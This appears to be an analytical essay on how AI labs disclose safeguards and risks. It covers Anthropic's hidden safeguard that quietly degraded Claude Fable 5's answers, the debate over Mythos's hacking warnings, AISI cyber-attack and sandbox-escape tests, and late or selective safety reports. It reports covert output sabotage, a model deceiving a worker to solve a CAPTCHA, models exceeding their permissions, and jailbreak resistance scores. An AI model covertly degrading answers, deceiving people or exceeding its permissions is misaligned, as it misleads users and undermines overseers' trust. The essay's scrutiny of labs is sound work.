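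For someone like Ready, a bad answer would far more likely have come from a confused model than from the safeguard. If 5% of Fable's answers are bad for ordinary reasons and the safeguard spoils another 0.03%, it would cause only about one bad answer in 170. At an organization where it weakened 30% of requests, it would cause about nine in ten. But Ready couldn't check the 0.03% figure or know which kind of organization Anthropic's filter would classify a travel app as.

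### What the critics and Anthropic argued

Within hours, researchers, developers and policy experts were attacking the safeguard on social media. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected many of their arguments. Lambert called the secrecy "appalling" and Anthropic "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, thought the "secret sabotage" supported the view that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's project to build an AI scientist, complained that the restrictions would hold back work on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

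Neyshabur's complaint fits the visible biology filter better than the hidden safeguard, which Anthropic had aimed at a narrow set of engineering tasks. Ball's complaint is harder to answer because a restriction that slows down less careful developers also slows down competitors, and outsiders can't tell from the restriction alone which motive lies behind it.

Anthropic's safety argument predated the protest. In its *System Card* (2026), the company worried about "accelerating other AI developers" who might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Five days before the launch, it also published an essay saying the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. After the protest, Anthropic added a national security argument. It told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its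 AI will now tell users*, that the United States and its allies led in advanced chips and the software that runs on them, and that it didn't want Claude to help adversaries catch up. It also noted that its terms already forbade using Claude to build competing models, and called such terms standard in the industry.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, questioned whether the restriction would slow AI progress, because Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while weakening it for everyone else. He proposed that the leading lab instead stop using its top model for this work and let everyone else use it, so that the frontier stays where it is. But the frontier would move again once another lab caught up, and by then several labs would be close together, which is more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. Howard's criticism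 of Anthropic still holds, though, because a lab worried about the overall pace of AI has as much reason to restrain itself as to restrain its rivals.

Giving trusted outsiders full access would be one way to test the motive. In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Lambert proposed a programme for academics and nonprofit researchers, who don't compete with Anthropic for customers. Anthropic was already setting up something similar for vetted biologists. Refusing to do the same for AI researchers would look more like protecting a lead, though a lab could fear that any method it helped an academic publish would still reach its rivals.

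### Why Anthropic hid it, and what it gave up

Late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. Requests about frontier development would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as cybersecurity and biology requests already did, and developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal. The company apologized and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff."

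*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's fuller explanation for hiding the safeguard. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time to achieve. It could target a hidden one more narrowly and "ship quickly with very few false positives", meaning few harmless requests caught by mistake.

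By this account, Anthropic could launch quickly with a narrow hidden safeguard, launch quickly with a visible one that caught many harmless requests, or wait until it had a precise visible one. It chose the hidden safeguard, then switched to the imprecise visible one because of the protest, but the launch date didn't change. Anthropic says in the revised system card that it prioritized the filters' robustness and coverage over their precision "in order to launch Fable more quickly".

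Anthropic's hurry is relevant to the claim that labs put speed before caution, but the company doesn't say who it was hurrying for. Customers wanted the model, and Anthropic had just filed to go public. At least one leading critic, Lambert, would have preferred it to take longer, writing, "Don't release the model if you can't hit your safety targets."

Anthropic kept the restriction itself, and one of its help pages still lists a narrow set of frontier development tasks as restricted on both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which came out in September. Willison had welcomed the reversal but wanted the company to drop this category of refusals entirely. *Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes the same case by comparing the restriction to Microsoft forbidding developers to build rival applications on Windows. Lambert was sad about the restriction but had expected one eventually,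 and had lost more trust over Anthropic's silence about it. Because Anthropic gave way on the part that most angered people like Lambert, it could keep the rest with less backlash.

### Who the labs listened to

Hobbyists took part in all three protests, but it is hard to credit them with any of the reversals. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI says it listened to paying subscribers. Some of these were certainly enthusiasts, but they could also cancel their subscriptions, and the reversal did not extend to enthusiasts on the free plan.

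The prominent critics of Fable 5 were mostly professionals. Constantin (2026) observes in *Claude Fable 5 curbs* that Anthropic meant to keep out Chinese labs but met its fiercest opposition from Western researchers. These critics are few, and Anthropic would have lost little revenue even if all of them had cancelled. But they matter to the company because labs recruit from among them, other developers follow their advice about which model to use, and officials listen to some of them. Ball's criticism probably worried Anthropic more than a thousand angry posts from strangers would have, because Ball had worked in the White House and sympathizes with some of the company's safety work.

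Paying developers had a more practical complaint. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that researchers worried they had spent money on a model that didn't do what they expected. Customers had reason to be suspicious. Goldman notes that developers had complained earlier in the year about quiet changes that made Claude Code worse.

Enthusiasts did help spread the story, which went from one developer's blog to widely read newsletters and X accounts within a day. Most of those who shared it could never have triggered the safeguard themselves. Robert Scoble, a veteran technology blogger quoted in *Behold Mythos!*, had "never seen the AI community so angry at a major new model release". Without this audience, Anthropic might have heard the same objections from a few researchers in private and taken weeks to respond. This is a guess, because the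 researchers and the crowd were complaining at the same time.

### How protest gets labs to disclose more

OpenAI's first post about the update that made ChatGPT flatter users was short, and Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin". He was delighted when a much fuller account followed on 2 May. Pliny the Liberator, a well-known hacker, published what he said were ChatGPT's hidden instructions from before and after the rollback, and pointed to changes that might have caused the flattery. But according to OpenAI's second post, the main causes lay in training, which nobody outside the company could inspect, so outsiders could not have worked out the fuller account themselves.

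In that post OpenAI also promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when ratings look good, and to offer some early versions to volunteers for testing. The volunteers would presumably include many enthusiasts, and their written impressions would be considered before a launch. OpenAI also said it would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. Despite this promise to communicate better, it removed GPT-4o abruptly that August.

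Fable's users gained a more lasting change. Anthropic's developer documentation now includes a "frontier_llm" label for refusals, so a program can record when the safeguard acted. According to an Anthropic help page, the visible switching also applies to Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Researchers testing these models can now exclude the answers that came from Opus. This addresses one of the more serious objections, reported in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, that secret changes would stop academics from measuring what the model can do.

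### The price of safeguards and of admitting them

When Anthropic apologized, it warned that making the safeguard visible would probably cause it to catch more harmless requests. The company's other filters were already very sensitive. On Wednesday, they switched an Understanding AI writer to Opus 4.8 for asking "What is protein?" Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised Fable but called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

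Anthropic had said at launch that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no switch to Opus. Visible filters may therefore have interrupted up to 5% of sessions, yet the hidden safeguard caused more outrage while affecting only 0.03% of traffic. Sessions and traffic are different units, but that difference can't explain so large a gap. People evidently minded being deceived much more than being refused. This gives a lab a reason to prefer blunt, visible safeguards to precise, hidden ones, even if they inconvenience more people.

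Users also complain about blunt safeguards. In August, Anthropic changed its biology filter and cut the number of switches by about 85% in testing, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The change mainly helped with everyday health questions and education, and Anthropic still advised professional biologists against using the model for research. Complaints may have sped up the change, but the company had already said on launch day that it was working to block fewer harmless requests. In September it released Fable 5.1 with cybersecurity filters that made fewer mistakes than Fable 5's had at launch, according to its *System Card* (2026). Neither change is good evidence that users persuaded Anthropic to give up a safeguard it thought necessary.

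The effect on candour could be more harmful. The critics learned about the hidden safeguard because Anthropic disclosed it in one paragraph. Without that paragraph, outsiders would have had to notice that a model sometimes gave slightly worse answers to a few specialists, and then prove that this was deliberate.

Suppose a lab would lose 10 points of goodwill by admitting to an unpopular safeguard and 40 by getting caught with a secret one. Staying silent would then lose less goodwill on average if the chance of getting caught were below 25%. If critics were more lenient and an admission lost only 4 points, that threshold would fall to 10%. Even a safeguard that users can't detect carries some risk, because an employee might leak it. But if the public punishes an admission almost as severely as a cover-up, labs have little reason to admit anything.

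Anthropic got very little credit for its admission. Engadget wrongly reported that the company hadn't disclosed the restriction anywhere in its documentation. On 27 November, more than five months after the reversal, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* described the hidden safeguard as if it were still in use, citing the June system card.

The critics could fairly reply that the lab disclosed the safeguard grudgingly, in one paragraph on page 13, and left it out of the launch post's description of the filters. If labs conclude that the critics were angry because the disclosure was hard to find, they will put the next one on the first page, but if they think the contents caused the anger, they may not publish one.

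So far there is no clear sign that Anthropic has become more secretive. When it revised the system card on 11 June, it listed the changes at the front and kept a section about the withdrawn safeguard. In that section, it disclosed that early prototypes of the safeguard, though not the launched version, had made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly in a way that looked like distress. It could easily have deleted this disclosure. However, the new description of the safeguard has no estimate of how much traffic it affects. The old figure would have been wrong for the broader filter, but Anthropic didn't replace it.

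## Warnings of danger and the charge that they are advertising

Two months before the argument over Fable 5's hidden safeguard, Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking to offer to the public. The announcement brought the company a great deal of publicity, and critics called it advertising. They argue that describing a product as too dangerous to release also tells people how powerful it is, which makes them want it more. In *The AI Mythos*, Naureckas (2026) parodies the pitch as saying that if we can destroy the world, "imagine what we can do for your hedge fund".

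The charge that warnings are advertising combines three claims: that the lab exaggerates the danger, that it benefits from talking about the danger, and that it chooses its words to get that benefit. Each claim needs separate evidence, because a true warning can still attract customers and a lab can sincerely give a false one.

### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text for several paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abuse. It first published only a small version, less than a tenth the size of the full model, then released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

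Many researchers found OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 excessive or self-serving. Anima Anandkumar, who led machine learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and making its work hard to reproduce. On r/MachineLearning, a forum for researchers and hobbyists, someone asked in mock concern whether to withhold a model trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that beginners practise on. In August 2019, two recent Brown University graduates published their own model of the same size as the full GPT-2, so OpenAI could no longer keep such a model from the public by withholding its own.

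When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the version released in August. People could evidently have used GPT-2 to mislead others, but holding back the full model for three more months probably prevented very little.

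thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, calls GPT-2 harmless in hindsight but considers the worry reasonable at the time, because OpenAI didn't know what cheap machine-written text would do. He argues that Mythos was a different case, since Anthropic was worried about a specific danger that it had already seen in testing.

The reaction to GPT-2 also suggests that enthusiasts don't always reward warnings. Reporters spread the warning widely, but much of the technical audience laughed at it.

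### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026, after the March leak had revealed that the model existed. In tests, Mythos had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws not yet known to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic reasoned that this skill would help people attack software as well as fix it, so it gave the model to defenders first.

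Anthropic provided access to the model through *Project Glasswing*, a security programme with 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Access was restricted, but the model was still a commercial product, priced at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

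*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the system card is 244 pages long and was the first Anthropic had published for a model it wasn't putting on general sale. Much of the card is calmer than the headlines. Anthropic concluded that "catastrophic risks remain low", and put the risk from misaligned models, which pursue goals their makers didn't intend, at "very low, but higher than for previous models". It called Mythos its best-behaved model yet but also probably its most dangerous in this respect, because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. Anthropic compared it to a skilled mountain guide, whose clients may be in more danger than a novice's because the guide takes them on harder climbs.

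Anthropic added in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing severe risks, hadn't required it to withhold Mythos. The restriction was voluntary, which is consistent with either caution or a wish for publicity.

### What the critics disputed

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, published *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement … was overblown* the day after the launch. One reason was that the model had a much easier job than a real attacker, because Anthropic had turned off "sandboxing", a security layer that limits the damage when part of a program fails. This is true of a test on the Firefox browser. Almost every successful run in that test also relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed.

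But Anthropic disclosed all of this in the system card, along with a result that helps Marcus's case more. When outside testers tried Mythos against a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox, it found no new way to escape. The Firefox test therefore can't show that Mythos could take over an ordinary person's browser, though it does show a large improvement over Claude Opus 4.6, which had exploited the Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts.

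Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that Anthropic hadn't published false-positive rates, which would show how often the model reported a flaw that wasn't there. Without them, a claim to have found thousands of flaws is hard to interpret, since existing tools can also find many flaws if false alarms aren't counted. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and ten contain a serious flaw. A model that catches all ten but also flags 5% of the harmless ones produces about 500 false alarms, which someone has to check.

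Khlaaf's objection to the headline number is a good one, but it matters less for tests that require the model to produce a working attack, because a false alarm doesn't count as a success. Later patching records also suggest that AI tools were finding many real flaws, although the records don't show how many false reports the tools also produced or how many of the real flaws Mythos found.

Marcus also argued that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did. The computer scientist Cal Newport developed this point in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*. He cited an experiment by the AI security expert Stanislav Fort in which all eight cheap models tested found a decades-old flaw that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos's abilities. Newport also cited a similar finding announced by the chief executive of Hugging Face, which hosts open models.

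A reader replied under Newport's post that these were the same experiment, which Fort had carried out with the company Aisle. The reader quoted Aisle's caveat that the models had received the flawed function directly, often with hints. In the example above, this would mean giving a model one of the ten bad functions and asking what is wrong with it. That doesn't test whether the model could find that function among 10,000, and a model that called every function flawed would also pass. Aisle answered that a well-designed system can narrow the search before the model sees the code, but the reader pointed out that Aisle hadn't tested that step.

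The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, made a more systematic comparison. It found that the best open-weight models matched closed models from about four months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. In 2025 they had been 6 to 10 months behind. AISI cautioned that this didn't predict whether open models would repeat the latest jump, by Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A gap of about four months would fit Marcus's view that Mythos was more sophisticated than the open models but perhaps not far ahead. It would also leave defenders little time to prepare.

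Both critics also called the improvement incremental. On CyberGym, a test in which models reproduce known flaws in real software, Mythos scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. Newport considers this solid progress but not a nightmare. He adds that the skill wasn't new, since Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 zero-day flaws.

The same scores also mean that Mythos failed half as often, and modest gains in reliability can matter a lot in an attack with many steps. If a model gets each of 32 steps right 90% of the time and can't retry, it will complete about 3% of its attacks. At 96%, it will complete about 27%. So "incremental" and "much more dangerous" can both accurately describe one model.

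### How the warning held up in outside tests

Newport advised people to discount AI companies' claims almost entirely until someone independent had checked them. AISI published such a check, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, within about a week of the announcement. The institute tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it. It averaged 22 steps, and Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

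AISI repeated the exercise as models improved. Shah (2026) gives the May results for a newer version of Mythos in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, and Constantin (2026) gives the December figures in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Published in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Attacks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
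| April | Mythos Preview | Small and weakly defended | 3 of 10 |
| April | Mythos Preview | Industrial equipment | None |
| May | Newer Mythos Preview | Small and weakly defended | 6 of 10 |
| May | Newer Mythos Preview | Industrial equipment | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Hardened company network | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Hardened company network | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Hardened company network | 12 of 12 |

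Some of these differences could be luck. If the two versions of Mythos were equally good on the weakly defended network, chance would still favour the newer one at least this much nearly one time in five. The December results are much harder to explain by luck.

The developer Simon Willison, who linked to the April tests in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, concluded that they backed up Anthropic's claims. The tests support the claim that Mythos was unusually capable, but they don't establish that it could break into almost anything, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI itself said it couldn't tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system.

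The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's model reached a similar level to Mythos within weeks. AISI took this as a sign that hacking ability was a by-product of general progress in coding and reasoning. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public, so any head start Anthropic gave defenders by holding Mythos back was shorter than it might have hoped.

AISI spent five months building the harder network used in December and did not deliberately leave a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing to break into it. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." But according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the model had its safeguards switched off, faced no security team and got a head start from a setup error. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*,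 an evaluation of the earlier Astra model by the security company Irregular, found a meaningful risk to real systems but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

These results from OpenAI's models support the prediction in Anthropic's leaked March draft that more models with dangerous hacking skills would soon follow, but they can't confirm what Anthropic said about Mythos. Someone who dismissed the April announcement as hype would have been badly prepared for what happened in December.

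### AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026

A model's test performance is only indirect evidence of danger to the public. For several months after the Mythos announcement, the more direct evidence favoured the sceptics. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries warned that AI would transform hacking within months. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that by 22 September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

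In early November, officials were still describing the problem mostly as a forecast. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. He gave the example of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, whose developers had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Experts hadn't yet seen attackers exploit flaws at a matching rate.

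Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organizations in several sectors had reported incidents, and an AI attack tool was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October.

This seems to vindicate the warning only in part. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers used cheap open models, or commercial ones through illegally resold access, and exploited only known weaknesses. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. Anthropic had warned mainly about a model that could find unknown flaws. The attacks organizations faced in the autumn were closer to the problem Marcus and Newport had described, in which ordinary models are already good enough to cause trouble. Those models did cause trouble, however, and Marcus and Newport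 had both presented the availability of cheap models as a reason to worry less about Mythos.

Judging the warning by the attacks that followed can also mislead. If Glasswing's partners fixed serious flaws before attackers could find them, they prevented some of the damage that would have proved Anthropic right. Estimating how much they prevented would require knowing which flaws Mythos found, when the partners fixed them, and how soon other models could have found the same ones.

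The danger was real, but in April it was less immediate than much press coverage suggested. Marcus's advice not to panic holds up better than his and Newport's suggestion that little had changed.

### What Anthropic gained

The announcement was excellent publicity. Thomas Friedman of the New York Times put aside a column about a war to write about Mythos, and called Anthropic's decision a "terrifying warning sign". Marcus writes in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply afterwards.

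But the warning may not have caused the rise in valuation. Anthropic had also built a much better model, and investors would have paid for that anyway. Nobody can observe how they would have valued the company if it had sold the same model without calling it dangerous. The public version, Fable 5, cost twice as much as Anthropic's previous flagship, Opus 4.8, according to *Behold Mythos!*, but customers may have paid for better code regardless of the warning.

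Holding the model back also cost Anthropic money. It went nine weeks without selling its best model to the public, and it gave away $100 million in usage credits. The credits probably cost it less than $100 million, since that figure is at list prices, and they let some of the world's largest companies get used to the model. Mythos was also expensive to run, and if Anthropic lacked the chips to serve everyone, it may have lost few sales by waiting.

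OpenAI's later conduct suggests that a lab can warn that a model is dangerous without giving up subscription revenue. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking ability but still put it on sale in November, relying on safeguards in which it had invested heavily. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get round its rules on hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A lab that wanted only publicity could do the same, so Anthropic's delay makes publicity a less convincing explanation on its own, unless a shortage of chips was the real reason for the delay.

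Frightening people may also hurt the industry in the long run. The State of AI, a business site, argues that the public eventually believed the labs' warnings and turned against the labs. It cites a Quinnipiac poll in which the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55% in a year. The poll came out in March, before the Mythos announcement, and people had plenty of other reasons to dislike AI, so it can't measure how much the Mythos warning hurt Anthropic.

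None of this evidence separates the influence of enthusiasts from that of other audiences. Investors, security departments, officials and newspaper readers could also reward Anthropic for its warning, and most enthusiasts couldn't try the model. No study has measured whether the warning made enthusiasts like Anthropic more.

### Whether Anthropic chose its words to sell

The law firm Stephenson Harwood observes in *That Mythos moment* that AISI could test what Mythos did, but that judging Anthropic's motives wasn't its job. Marcus infers those motives from a pattern he calls "scare, hype, release", and points out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who worked on the GPT-2 announcement, later moved to Anthropic. He took Anthropic's release of Fable 5 in June as proof that Mythos had never been too dangerous. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026)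 also remarked on how quickly the company went from finding no existing safeguard sufficient to selling a public version.

The June release is weaker evidence for the charge than it looks. Anthropic had written in the April system card that it was developing safeguards for models it would release generally, and had described which hacking requests it planned to block. Fable 5 came with such filters, and the less restricted version still went only to selected users. The people involved gave similar warnings seven years apart, which would be expected of habitual promoters but also of people who had worried about AI the whole time.

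In the two-audience model, a lab that gets a large enough reward for warnings will call every model dangerous, even ordinary ones. Anthropic had used Opus 4.6 to find more than 500 previously unknown software flaws, which could have supported an alarming warning, but it released that model to everyone. It kept its strongest warning for a model that then did better than any other in AISI's tests. This is consistent with a lab basing its warnings on its results, at least for these two models.

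A company can sincerely believe a warning and still word it to promote its product. The line that most alarmed people, about thousands of serious flaws in "every major operating system and web browser", was in the announcement. The failed sandbox test, the two patched Firefox flaws and the conclusion that catastrophic risks were low were in a 244-page document. This isn't proof that Anthropic planned the contrast, since companies normally lead with their most important news. But it could have put one sentence about the limits next to the claim.

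The omissions in OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 are harder to excuse. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) examines a much-repeated story from the card, in which the model got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA. OpenAI left out the prompts and interventions by people that helped the model, which made it seem more independent than it was. The article suggests that companies tell such stories because awe is "the best advertising money can't buy". The cuts all made the story more impressive, though OpenAI may simply have been summarizing.

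Other critics suspect that the warnings are meant to distract. Emily Bender, a linguist, sees them as "unsubstantiated claims of power" that draw attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Her criticism applies better to talk of human extinction than to the warnings about Mythos, because people already suffer from hacking and AISI has since substantiated much of the claim.

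In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport accuses labs of "doom trolling" and asks them to behave like normal consumer companies by explaining their products' benefits and saying that they don't intend to cause a catastrophe. But normal companies also have to warn people about products that could injure them, so whether Newport's advice is good depends on how dangerous the product is. A lab that had followed it with Astra would have kept quiet about a real risk.

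Suspicion of warnings also carries a risk. One of Marcus's readers recalled rumours in 2024 that OpenAI's Strawberry model was too dangerous to release, and called this a common trick to grab headlines. If security departments come to think the same, they may ignore a warning they should act on. Independent tests reduce this problem because people can act on the results without trusting the lab. After AISI published its December findings, the NCSC responded with a post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, and organizations didn't have to take OpenAI's word for the danger.

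## What safety reports include, omit and delay

OpenAI's shortened story about GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA appeared in a system card, which readers tend to trust more than a launch post. Outsiders can't see why a lab writes a card the way it does, but they can compare the card with other evidence. They can look for four kinds of distortion:

1. The lab leaves out a risk it knew about. Proving this takes a second source, such as an outside tester's own report, an accident or a former employee.
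2. The lab publishes late, so people can use the model before they can read about its risks. Checking this takes only two dates.
3. The lab includes a finding but puts it where few people will see it. Readers can check whether it also appears in the launch post or the summary.
4. The lab dramatises a finding, so that it sounds more impressive or alarming than the test supports. Checking this takes a full record of the test, or somebody else's attempt to repeat it.

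A lab can do any of these without writing a false sentence, and sometimes by accident.

Omissions are the hardest to detect, and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the kind of result that a lab could leave out. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, received the model on 26 October. With one layer of safeguards switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening, although comparable versions of the previous Astra model had refused. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every time. A lab could truthfully describe only the final variant without mentioning that a tester had found a problem in the three weeks before launch. SecureBio published its own account on 2 December, 15 days after the model's public release.

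### Launch dates and card dates

| Model | Public launch | First safety report | Lab's explanation for any gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025, as a preview | 16 April 2025 | A report was "forthcoming", with a fuller one after general release |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No separate card | "Not a frontier model" |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | By 20 August 2025 | None known |
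| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | Same day | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Same day | |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Same day | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Same day | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | October 2026 | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | By 11 November 2026 | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | Same day | |

The long delays in publishing cards all began between March and July 2025. Enthusiasts are hardly less eager for new models now, so eagerness alone can't make a card late. But most of these models come from the labs with the best records. Z.ai, by contrast, launched GLM-5.3-Flash in August 2026 with no apparent safety report.

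Google told a reporter on 2 April 2025 that a report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was "forthcoming", but Fortune (2025) was still waiting for it a week later. When the model card appeared, an AI governance expert quoted in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) called it "meager" and "worrisome". Google said in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that it would publish a detailed technical report only after making the 2.5 series generally available. It was treating the preview as less than a release, much as Z.ai later did with Ox Alpha.

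In the April card, Google also promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". When it updated the card on 9 May, it dropped that sentence from the introduction and wrote that it might periodically add new evaluations to its cards. A longer report followed in late June. British lawmakers later accused Google of a breach of trust, and the company answered that outside testers, including the UK's AISI, had checked the model, according to Fortune (2025). Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page now gives only the date of the last update, 27 June 2025, so measuring the original delay requires old copies of the card or news stories.

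OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers in April without a safety report. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the model wasn't advanced enough to need one, though it beat some of OpenAI's existing models at programming. *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* adds OpenAI's later argument that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with it. When GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT the following month, VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reported some safety scores that developers choosing a model in April could have used. GPT-4.1 scored 0.23 on one test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's rules, behind o3 and GPT-4o-mini. It scored 0.96 on jailbreaks written by people.

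xAI launched Grok 4 with an hour-long demonstration in which Musk called it "post-graduate, Ph.D. level in everything". Nobody on stage mentioned that Grok had been spouting antisemitic ideas the day before, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025), although Musk had addressed it separately. A week later there was still no system card, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported. The date on xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), 20 August, is that of the last update, so a first version may have come out earlier. Microsoft, which sells access to Grok 4, did its own tests. On Microsoft's *Grok 4* page, the company warns customers that the model is "less aligned" than others it had evaluated and offered in the same way.

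Under disclosure theory, results published late should be worse than those published on time. GPT-4.1's jailbreak score and Microsoft's assessment of Grok 4 fit this pattern, but two models are weak evidence, and labs also publish poor results on time.

A safety report can come out on time but after people have started discussing the model. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's new model on 30 September 2026 as "rolling out soon", and the model opened to everyone on 13 October. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is dated October, so enthusiasts had the announcement before the report. Google wasn't late by the usual standard, since few people could use the model in September. But when a lab announces a model first and publishes the report at release, people have time to form an opinion from the lab's own claims.

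### What readers took from a leaked card

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) appeared on a public server a few hours before the launch. Google took it down, but someone had already copied the PDF to Hugging Face. Another reader typed out the benchmark table on the social network Bluesky, and timkellogg.me's *Gemini 3 model card leaked* (2025) preserves it. Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, compared with 26.5% for GPT-5.1. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, it scored 31.1%, compared with 17.6% for GPT-5.1.

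This reader treated a safety document as an early source of benchmark scores. One thread can't establish how common that is, but it would be unsurprising when a document leaks before the model is released. If many fans skip the safety pages, they have little direct influence over what a lab writes there, because they can't object to what they haven't read. They could still give labs a reason to fill cards with benchmark scores. Passages that affect fans' own use of the model are an exception. For example, word of the hidden safeguard in Fable 5's card spread after a few people found it.

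Google wrote in the official version of the Gemini 3 Pro card that it had included more essential information than in previous cards. Enthusiasts' reasons for reading the cards, whatever they were, did not stop Google from adding information.

### One model in a launch post and a system card

OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra in three documents and recorded its later changes, so readers can check where it put its caveats. The launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, introduces "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". OpenAI had built a new test, informed by the Hugging Face break-in, of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time. Astra did so 0% of the time.

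A 0% failure rate is stronger evidence when it comes from more attempts. If a model behaves well 100 times out of 100, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would mean many failures over millions of tasks. The result is also weaker evidence if the model was trained on similar situations.

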